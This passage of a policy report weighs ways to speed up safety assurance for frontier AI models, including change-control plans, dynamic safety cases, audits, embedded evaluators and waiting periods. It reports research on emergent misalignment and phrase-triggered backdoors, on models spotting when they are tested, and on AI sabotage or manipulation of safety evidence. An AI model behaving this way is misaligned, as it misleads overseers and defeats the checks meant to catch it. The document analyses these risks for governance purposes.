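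NIST also has shorter procedures for changes, including one for security repairs. Another lets a vendor avoid a full submission if an update affects less than 30% of the module's security-relevant features. The laboratory tests what changed and runs a standard set of regression tests to check that the update has not broken anything else. The percentage limits how much the laboratory has to re-examine, but it is a poor measure of danger, because one small mistake in the code that generates random numbers can ruin all the encryption that relies on it.

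The programme has been changing standards at the same time. NIST planned to move the remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Agencies can keep using those modules in existing systems if they assess and accept the risk. As with the Standard Mail Guard, buyers rely on their own judgement when a certificate is missing or out of date.

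### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

A regulator can also approve some changes in advance. In December 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clear authority to do this for medical devices. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

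The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that plans for AI devices have three parts. The manufacturer first describes each planned change, such as retraining the software to work with images from another scanner. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

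The protocol must include the pass marks. For example, a manufacturer might promise that a retrained version will detect at least 95% of tumours without raising the rate of false alarms. It should test that version on data kept separate from the training data. If the version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Because the FDA agrees to the pass marks in advance, the manufacturer can't relax them later to meet a launch date.

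One of the FDA's examples is software that watches patients in intensive care and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while still catching as many real emergencies. A retrained version that does both can go into use. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The plan does not cover prediction, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission before it can claim this ability, even though the product may be better.

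Congress also guarded against gradual drift. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed, not one its maker later changed under the plan.

By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, but only a small minority had such a plan. The option is fairly new, and a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before it has seen how the device performs in hospitals. Many manufacturers may also have little need for a plan because they seldom retrain their software.

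A frontier developer could use a similar plan for its safeguards, agreeing in advance that any new version of a biological weapons filter must catch a stated share of dangerous requests and block no more than a stated share of harmless ones. A plan for a whole new model would be much harder to write. A medical device has a fixed purpose, but people buy a new general-purpose model largely because it can do things the old one couldn't, so most major releases would resemble the software that learned to predict.

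### Dynamic safety cases

Buhl and colleagues left open when and how developers should update a frontier model's safety case after deployment. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) take up that question in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They note that other industries seldom have to revise safety cases after a product enters service, and that revising one by hand is expensive. They propose a system that partly automates this work, using two methods from self-driving cars.

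With the first method, developers write the safety argument in a form that software can check, and they link each part to records about the model. If a developer replaces the model or a test result changes, the software flags the claims that no longer match the records. The second method attaches a measurable limit, called a safety performance indicator, to a claim. If the claim is that users can rarely get past a filter, the developer might set a limit of two successful jailbreaks a month. A third jailbreak in the same month would show that the claim needs review, even if nobody had changed the model or the filter.

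Cârlan and colleagues apply the system to a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. People still have to decide whether a flagged claim is false and what to do about it. The researchers also stress that the first version of the argument has to be right, especially for the most severe risks. The software can only follow dependencies that somebody has recorded, so it may report that a case is consistent even when the case omits a hazard. Feakins and colleagues later address part of this weakness by asking developers to keep a hazard log from the start of development, though people still have to recognise a hazard to log it.

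### The EU's rules for similar models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed rules on when evidence about one frontier model can count towards the assessment of another. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Before a developer puts one of its most powerful models on the European market, it must complete a full assessment of the severe risks that the Code covers and, by the time of release, send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. If the report is not ready, the developer can send a shorter interim version and then the full one within 15 business days.

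The rules impose a duty to assess and explain, but the model's release does not have to wait for a certificate or for the AI Office to approve the report.

A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to an earlier reference model, normally one that has been through the full process, if it meets three conditions separately for each risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause that kind of harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. And the developer must know of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

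If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk, but it still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks. This exemption could matter a good deal, given how little time outside evaluators get. However, the benchmark condition rules out any model that sets a new record on tests of the particular risk, which excludes most of the models that worry people. GPT-5.1 had a slightly lower general score than GPT-5 and might have qualified if it also scored no higher on those tests.

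The Code also lists events that should prompt a developer to update its report, including further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and a discovery that undermines the original tests. If the developer itself is making the change, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the European market. It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

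Even without such an event, developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the current model counts as similarly safe for every risk they have identified. At the pace of recent releases, the exception for upcoming models could apply often.

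### One analysis for several models

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a wider form of reuse, in which a developer might write a single analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. Anthropic does not define the category. The footnote is part of its recommendations for the whole industry, under which third parties would decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

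The idea resembles the generic safety case for a railway interlocking, and an analysis of a category of models would have to state its limits just as clearly. It might cover every model that scores below a certain level on tests of biological knowledge, has no access to laboratory equipment and runs behind a particular filter. A developer could then check a new model against those limits in days, provided the tests were good enough to show whether it belonged in the category.

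Anthropic uses the idea more modestly in its own commitments. It expects to analyse similar models together in its regular Risk Reports, and must justify each grouping. Between those reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It does the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

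The policy gives no number for "significantly", so Anthropic has to judge when the old analysis no longer covers a model. The rule for public releases also depends only on capability, so it would not apply to a new model that was more inclined to deceive people but no more capable than its predecessor. The rule for internal models might apply if Anthropic's staff were using the same model and somebody had noticed the change.

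### A retrained model with the same safeguards

Suppose assessors have accepted a safety case for model A, which anyone with an account can use. The developer then trains A further to improve its programming and calls the result model B. It plans to offer B to the same users, on the same servers and behind the same filters. The table covers some of the claims in A's safety case.

| Claim about model A | What the claim depends on | Can the developer reuse it for model B? |
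|---|---|---|
| Criminals are unlikely to steal the model | Servers, access controls, staff procedures | Yes, unless B is valuable enough to attract stronger attackers |
| Banned users cannot easily return | Identity checks on new accounts | Yes |
| The filter recognises dangerous requests | The filter and the requests people make | Mostly, though people may ask a better programmer for new things |
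| The filter recognises dangerous answers | The filter and the way the model writes | Only after a new test with B's answers |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | The model's training | No |
| The model is not able to help with a major cyberattack | The model's training and the tools it can use | No, unless B stays within a margin that the case allowed for |
| The model does not deceive its users | The model's training | No |
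| The overall risk is acceptable | All the other claims | Not until the developer has settled the rest |

A "no" means that the old evidence no longer supports the claim. The claim may still be true, and new tests may soon confirm it. But the developer has the burden of proof, so the developer cannot assume that B refuses dangerous requests just because A did.

A claim about one safeguard can also remain true after a change while the overall protection weakens. Suppose A refused 90% of dangerous requests and the filter caught 95% of the dangerous answers A gave. Only 0.5% of dangerous requests would then succeed. If B refused just 66%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in SecureBio's test, 1.7% would succeed, more than three times as many, even though the filter still caught 95% of dangerous answers. The developer therefore has to recalculate the overall risk even when a safeguard has not changed.

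A developer could plan for some of this. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for capability gains from better tools and prompts, and from a limited amount of extra training, measured relative to the computing power used in pretraining. If B stayed within this allowance, the old argument about cyberattacks might still hold. But the allowance covers only capability, so it would not support the claims about refusals or deception.

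Suppose, for illustration, that the case for A took 12 weeks: four on theft and accounts, two on the filter, and six on the model's abilities and behaviour. For B, the developer would have to repeat the last six weeks and perhaps one of the two on the filter. Seven weeks instead of 12 is a useful saving, but it is still about as long as the usual gap between OpenAI's models. If the developer had kept model A and replaced only the filter, it would have had to repeat only two weeks of work.

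So incremental assurance saves the most time on changes to the software and procedures around a model, including the frequent repairs developers make after someone finds a jailbreak. It saves the least on major new models, and the argument from speed is mainly about those releases.

### Why similarity is hard to establish

When engineers change a conventional program, they can usually point to the lines they altered and trace which other parts use them. The designers of security kernels went further and gathered the security-critical code in one place. A neural network has no comparable divisions. Training adjusts a very large number of weights at once, and the same weights contribute to many abilities. A developer can therefore list every weight that changed between two versions of a model and still not know how its behaviour changed.

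Experiments have shown that a small amount of training can affect a model's behavior far beyond the task it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

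Two further results from the same experiments are a problem for approving models by comparison. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the wider effect disappeared, although the code was the same. An assessor who looked only at the code could not have predicted which model would misbehave. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. It would have looked much like the original in any test that left out the phrase.

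These experiments deliberately used flawed data, and most updates to a commercial model probably don't change its behaviour so dramatically. But the experiments show that a developer cannot infer how much a model's behaviour has changed from the amount or subject of the extra training. In the worked example, the developer trained B only to program better, but must also test B's honesty.

Equal benchmark scores do not show that two models are equally safe, especially if the newer one is better at recognising when it is being tested. Researchers are developing ways to compare two models' internal workings directly, but none of these methods can yet give an assessor a complete list of what changed.

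Small differences also add up. An assessor who compared each new leader on Epoch AI's index with the one before, and accepted any rise of two points as minor, would let through about 14 points in a year without ever seeing a significant change. Comparing each model with the last one fully assessed would prevent this. Congress took a similar approach to medical devices. Once the difference grew too large, the developer would have to start a new case.

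Developers can reuse more of the evidence when the model changes if the safety case rests mainly on a guard that stays the same, rather than on the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest such a guard, which plays a role similar to a security kernel's. The guard must still be able to recognise what is dangerous in a more capable model's work, so the developer would have to test the two together each time the model changes.

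## Tiered audits, periodic reports and fixed review times

Reusing old evidence helps least with a major new model, so other proposals would have assessors examine each such model afresh. They change the depth and timing of the assessment, and who does it, to try to fit the work into short release intervals. Most would remove an outsider's power to withhold approval until the evidence is good enough, which is the feature that makes heavyweight assurance slow.

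### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI developers. Each level reflects how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions, unlike an aircraft function's integrity level, which reflects how much harm a failure would do. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and also examine the company's other systems and how it makes safety decisions. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

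Level 1 describes the best audits that existed in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for every developer whose models are within a year of the best. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier, which requires access to more confidential information and a broader review of the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Depending on the level, auditors might interview staff and study a model's internals, its training process, and the company's computing use and decision records. A few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Testers such as SecureBio usually see much less.

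Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks, so they suggest different timetables for different subjects. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, respond to major events such as a new release or a serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor whatever changes constantly. They would state the conditions for each finding, which would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For example, a finding that a filter blocked dangerous requests would lapse when the developer replaced the filter, but findings about the company's board could stand.

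Unlike an aviation regulator, which can withhold a certificate, these auditors would report to the public, the company's board and sometimes a regulator. Brundage and colleagues look to insurers and government buyers to encourage developers to accept audits. At the two levels that are feasible today, auditors would also have to trust some of what the company told them.

### Tiers set by what a model can do

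Anthropic's policy uses tiers based on capability. It recommends that any developer in the industry whose model passes a threshold make a strong argument that the model is safe, with more demanding arguments for more dangerous abilities.

| A model that could... | The developer should argue convincingly that... |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
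| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Even well-resourced teams will not become significantly more likely to do so |
| Sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | It will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Neither hostile states nor the company's own staff, including its chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe, and it is unlikely to do so by itself |

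The evidence can be light when sabotage is only just plausible. At that stage, Anthropic thinks a developer may be able to rely heavily on the model's limited abilities. Later, the developer would probably need to restrict and monitor the model inside the company and show that the model is not inclined to deceive people. At the last threshold, AI might have done much of the research behind the safety argument, so Anthropic wants the analysis to consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

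Such tiers spare the makers of weaker models a lot of work, but they save frontier developers much less, because frontier models reach each threshold first. The tiers are also less specific than aviation's levels. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, while Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

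### Reports that do not wait for a release

Anthropic's commitments separate its main risk assessment from its release dates. It can launch a model without first finishing the assessment, so launch dates put less pressure on the people writing it. The assessment is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. Each report gives the evidence on the models, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk.

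The drawback is that a model can come into use long before a report covers it. Each report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, the first report to cover it might not appear for seven months. Only a model that Anthropic judged significantly more capable would get a separate analysis sooner. At the recent pace of one new Opus model every ten and a half weeks, two or three could come out between reports six months apart.

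Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the reasoning, the redactions and the company's conduct, but they cannot stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will often approve the report before the reviewers comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before its board considers the report.

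Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to build on that law and similar ones in California and New York. Under its plan, an auditor would check every year whether each large developer was complying with the safety rules and following its own safety framework. Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title, objects that such an audit would not test whether the developer's public safety reports were complete.

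Anthropic released five more Opus models in the 371 days after Opus 4, so a yearly audit could not assess each one before customers started using it. Such an audit is better suited to checking procedures, such as who may approve a release and whether staff can safely report concerns. By the time an auditor discovered that a company had skipped a test, customers might have been using the model for months.

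*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53, which inspired the other two laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Policymakers can then use what they learn to write better rules, similar to the iteration Karnofsky recommended in 2024.

When Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, they also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such a pledge does not by itself determine how much the auditors will see or what a company must do about a bad result.

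### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company can redact a few limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. METR can object publicly to a redaction, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

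Evaluators who work inside a company can start much earlier. They could read incident reports and prepare tests while a model is still in training, whereas an evaluator given a finished model for four days must spend part of that time working out what to test. METR published findings about a month after Anthropic announced the arrangement. According to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so the finding matters for how the company classifies its models.

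METR has no power to stop a release, although the prospect of a critical report may restrain Anthropic. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the comparison works against the company, because large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, he says, and would inevitably miss things. METR also lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have, since it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

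### Checks before training and internal use

A check before public release can come too late. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a powerful model can pose unacceptable risks while only its developer is using it, and thieves might steal it even if nobody is using it. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and test for dangerous abilities earlier.

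AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release without also delaying development and internal use. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos from the public for four months. During such a delay, a company can use the unreleased model to build the next one, while most outsiders cannot examine either model.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before frontier training continues. Nobody can test a new model before its training run begins, so the developer would have to argue from earlier models, its own predictions and the security of its systems. Partway through the run, it could also test a checkpoint. The proposal would come close to a hold point in the nuclear industry if an independent body had to accept the safety case, but it would be more like OpenAI's decision to resume training after its September pause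 if the developer could accept its own case.

OpenAI introduced a more limited check for Astra, a required alignment evaluation before wider internal use. This check covers a danger that release testing would miss, but OpenAI runs it itself.

### A minimum wait

Amodei's November essay proposes that companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will start with 14 days and may lengthen the wait over time. The commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), covers only research to improve the capabilities of future models. As worded, it would let Anthropic release the new model to customers or use it for safety research during the wait.

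The wait is mainly meant to prevent AI from improving itself ever faster, but it also guarantees some time for testing before the riskiest internal use begins. Fourteen days contain only ten working days, and miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* says that both AEF-1 and the EU's Code of Practice suggest at least 20 for many evaluations. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks of active work and produced preliminary results six days before release. A 60-day wait would leave room for an evaluation of that length and some repairs afterwards.

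The wait delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work g times as fast as the old one, and they must wait w days to use it. They could have done the same work in w/g days with the new model, so they lose w(1 − 1/g) days. If the new model makes research 20% faster, they lose ten days from a 60-day wait and just over two from a 14-day wait. If it doubles the pace, they lose 30 days and seven days respectively. The wait therefore slows a company most when each model speeds up research a lot, which is the situation Amodei fears.

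Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a more detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. The 60-day wait postponed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait postponed it by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Häggström, a mathematician who wants development to stop, says the 14-day offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Even if six generations of models each arrived 14 days late, the total delay would be only 84 days.

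### A deadline for the evaluator

Some US schemes instead limit how long the government may take. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for models that pass a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they first release such a model to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Thirty days covers the 20 working days that evaluators often need, but the government might get less.

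OpenAI's blueprint would eventually require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI would assess the model and its safeguards and could recommend improvements, but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

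Suppose an evaluation takes 28 days and the evaluator, busy with another model, starts ten days late. The evaluation would finish on day 38, so a 60-day minimum wait would leave 22 days to deal with the results. Under a 30-day deadline, the developer could release the model after only 20 days of evaluation. The minimum wait protects testing time, while the deadline protects the release schedule. Neither requires the model to pass, so once a minimum wait ends, the developer can release the model even if the tests found something alarming, unless another rule prevents it.

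Khan objects that OpenAI's deadline would bind developers least when the evaluator was most overloaded. She suggests extending the review for a limited time when CAISI misses the deadline. In the example, an extension of eight days would be enough. The developer would have a little less certainty but would not have to wait indefinitely. A heavyweight regulator would keep the model off the market until it finished its review, however late it started.

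Khan also sees a legitimate reason to deny CAISI a veto, since it would let a single government body control what companies could publish. But she thinks the remaining penalties (bad publicity and liability for severe harm) are least adequate for catastrophes, which a lawsuit cannot undo.

### Who can stop a release

Anthropic proposed a stronger regime in June, eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint. According to Khan, it would resemble the FAA's, and the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed the tests. Developers would then have to satisfy someone outside the company, but the delay would depend on how long the tests took.

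The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would have the government license private auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations, to check developers' claims and procedures. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, explains that an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that, before a model's release, nobody would have to decide whether it was safe. The emergency power would help only if an auditor noticed the danger in time.

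The US government has already stopped a release without such a law. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a jailbreak and told officials. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton argues that the government therefore has a veto in practice, but with no published criteria. Developers who oppose a formal veto because they want a predictable schedule may end up with an informal one that is much harder to plan for.

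The table compares the main schemes with heavyweight assurance, which would require an outsider to accept the evidence before use.

| Scheme | Trigger | Time | What the assessor sees | Power to stop a release | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit at Level 1 or 2 | A timetable or a major change | Periodic, with monitoring in between | Confidential records, more of them at Level 2 | None of its own | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor |
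| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every 3–6 months | 30 days for outside comments | A nearly complete report | None | Outside acceptance before release |
| Annual audit | Once a year | Up to a year between checks | Evidence of compliance | None before release | A check on each model |
| METR inside Anthropic | Continuous | No fixed period | Much of what internal risk staff see | None | Legal authority |
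| Anthropic's minimum wait | End of training | 14 days | Nothing guaranteed | None; it delays one internal use | Any requirement to pass a test |
| OpenAI's plan for CAISI | Planned release of a top model | A deadline set by law | The model and its safeguards | None | The duty to wait for a result |
| Voluntary federal scheme | A classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days | The model | None, since developers can decline to take part | Compulsory review |
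| FRONTIER Act | Signs of imminent catastrophe | 72 hours to alert the government | The company's claims and procedures | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model | A decision on safety before release |

### Too few evaluators

All the schemes except the minimum wait need skilled people, who are scarce. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically, and wants at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks that even with about $100 million, the main difficulty would be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them more. Running a model to test it is fairly cheap compared with training one.

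The number of people needed may still be manageable. Suppose five developers each release a major model every eight weeks, and one team takes four weeks to evaluate a model. A single team could evaluate only two of the five models every eight weeks, and under OpenAI's deadline rule the other three could be released without a completed evaluation. Three teams could keep up if the releases were evenly spaced. Each team would need specialists in several dangers, and more teams would help when releases came close together, but this is a far smaller task than inspecting every product in a large industry.

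Khan also argues that, because there are so few frontier developers, the government could assess their models itself instead of waiting for a private auditing industry to grow. That might be faster to set up, and the assessors would not depend on the companies for their income. But it would also give officials more power, which is the danger Sexton sees in the Fable 5 case.

### Relying on the developer's account

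The lighter schemes leave a lot of important evidence with the developer. The company often writes the first account of the risk, decides what to leave out and pays the auditor. thezvi has found the leading companies' recent risk reports revealing and sometimes embarrassing for the companies. But he doubts that legally requiring such reports would much affect a company that wanted to evade the rule. He thinks Meta, xAI and Anthropic could each satisfy the letter of it without doing the work honestly. Anthropic already has a compliance document for California's law that is separate from its own policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will write one account for the regulator and another for themselves.

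More access helps with this problem because it lets evaluators compare internal records with the published report. Changing who pays would help too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They would also standardise contracts so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that research centres funded by the US government help assess models under the voluntary federal scheme. These centres already employ people with security clearances and do not depend on AI companies for money. Involving them would add some time to the review.

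Tiers can also tempt developers to choose a classification that brings less scrutiny, because the developer often decides which tier applies to its own model. Anthropic judges whether a model is "highly capable", which helps determine whether an outside review is compulsory. Boeing similarly classified MCAS in a way that reduced the scrutiny the system received. Anthropic has some internal protection against misclassification, since at least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report and can object. METR's embedded staff could also challenge the classification in public.

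Giving the decision to a government does not automatically solve the problem. Under the voluntary federal scheme, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that no outsider could catch a mistake. It would be sounder for one body to define the tiers and another to apply them, with both independent of the developer.

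### A modest check for every developer

Defenders of lighter schemes can reply that a modest check on every developer may reduce risk more than a strict one that nobody adopts. Anthropic comes close to this argument when it says that society should care about the risk from the whole industry, and that Anthropic cannot by itself commit to its strictest recommendations.

In the earlier example, two developers had equal chances of being first to a dangerous capability. The careful developer's system carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's 20%, so total risk was 15%. If a modest check reduced each developer's risk by a quarter and delayed both equally, the total would fall to 11.25%. If the careful developer alone adopted strict assurance, which reduced its own risk to 2%, the total would be 11% if this caused no delay. But if delay lowered its chance of being first by even two percentage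 points, the modest check on both would result in lower total risk.

The comparison depends on whether the modest check reaches the less careful developer and makes its model safer. Voluntary schemes may attract mainly the companies that were already more careful. A law can reach the others, but a developer might comply by producing a better report about the same model. If the check reduced each developer's risk by only a twentieth, total risk would be 14.25%. Strict assurance by the careful developer alone would then be better as long as that developer kept at least a 32% chance of being first.

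A weak federal rule can also block stronger state rules. OpenAI wants its federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode those laws before CAISI had working tests, developers would temporarily face less oversight. Amodei thinks a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to demand more in most areas. That would make a modest check easier to strengthen as evaluators gained experience. Under OpenAI's plan, only Congress or a federal agency could adopt stricter rules on frontier safety.
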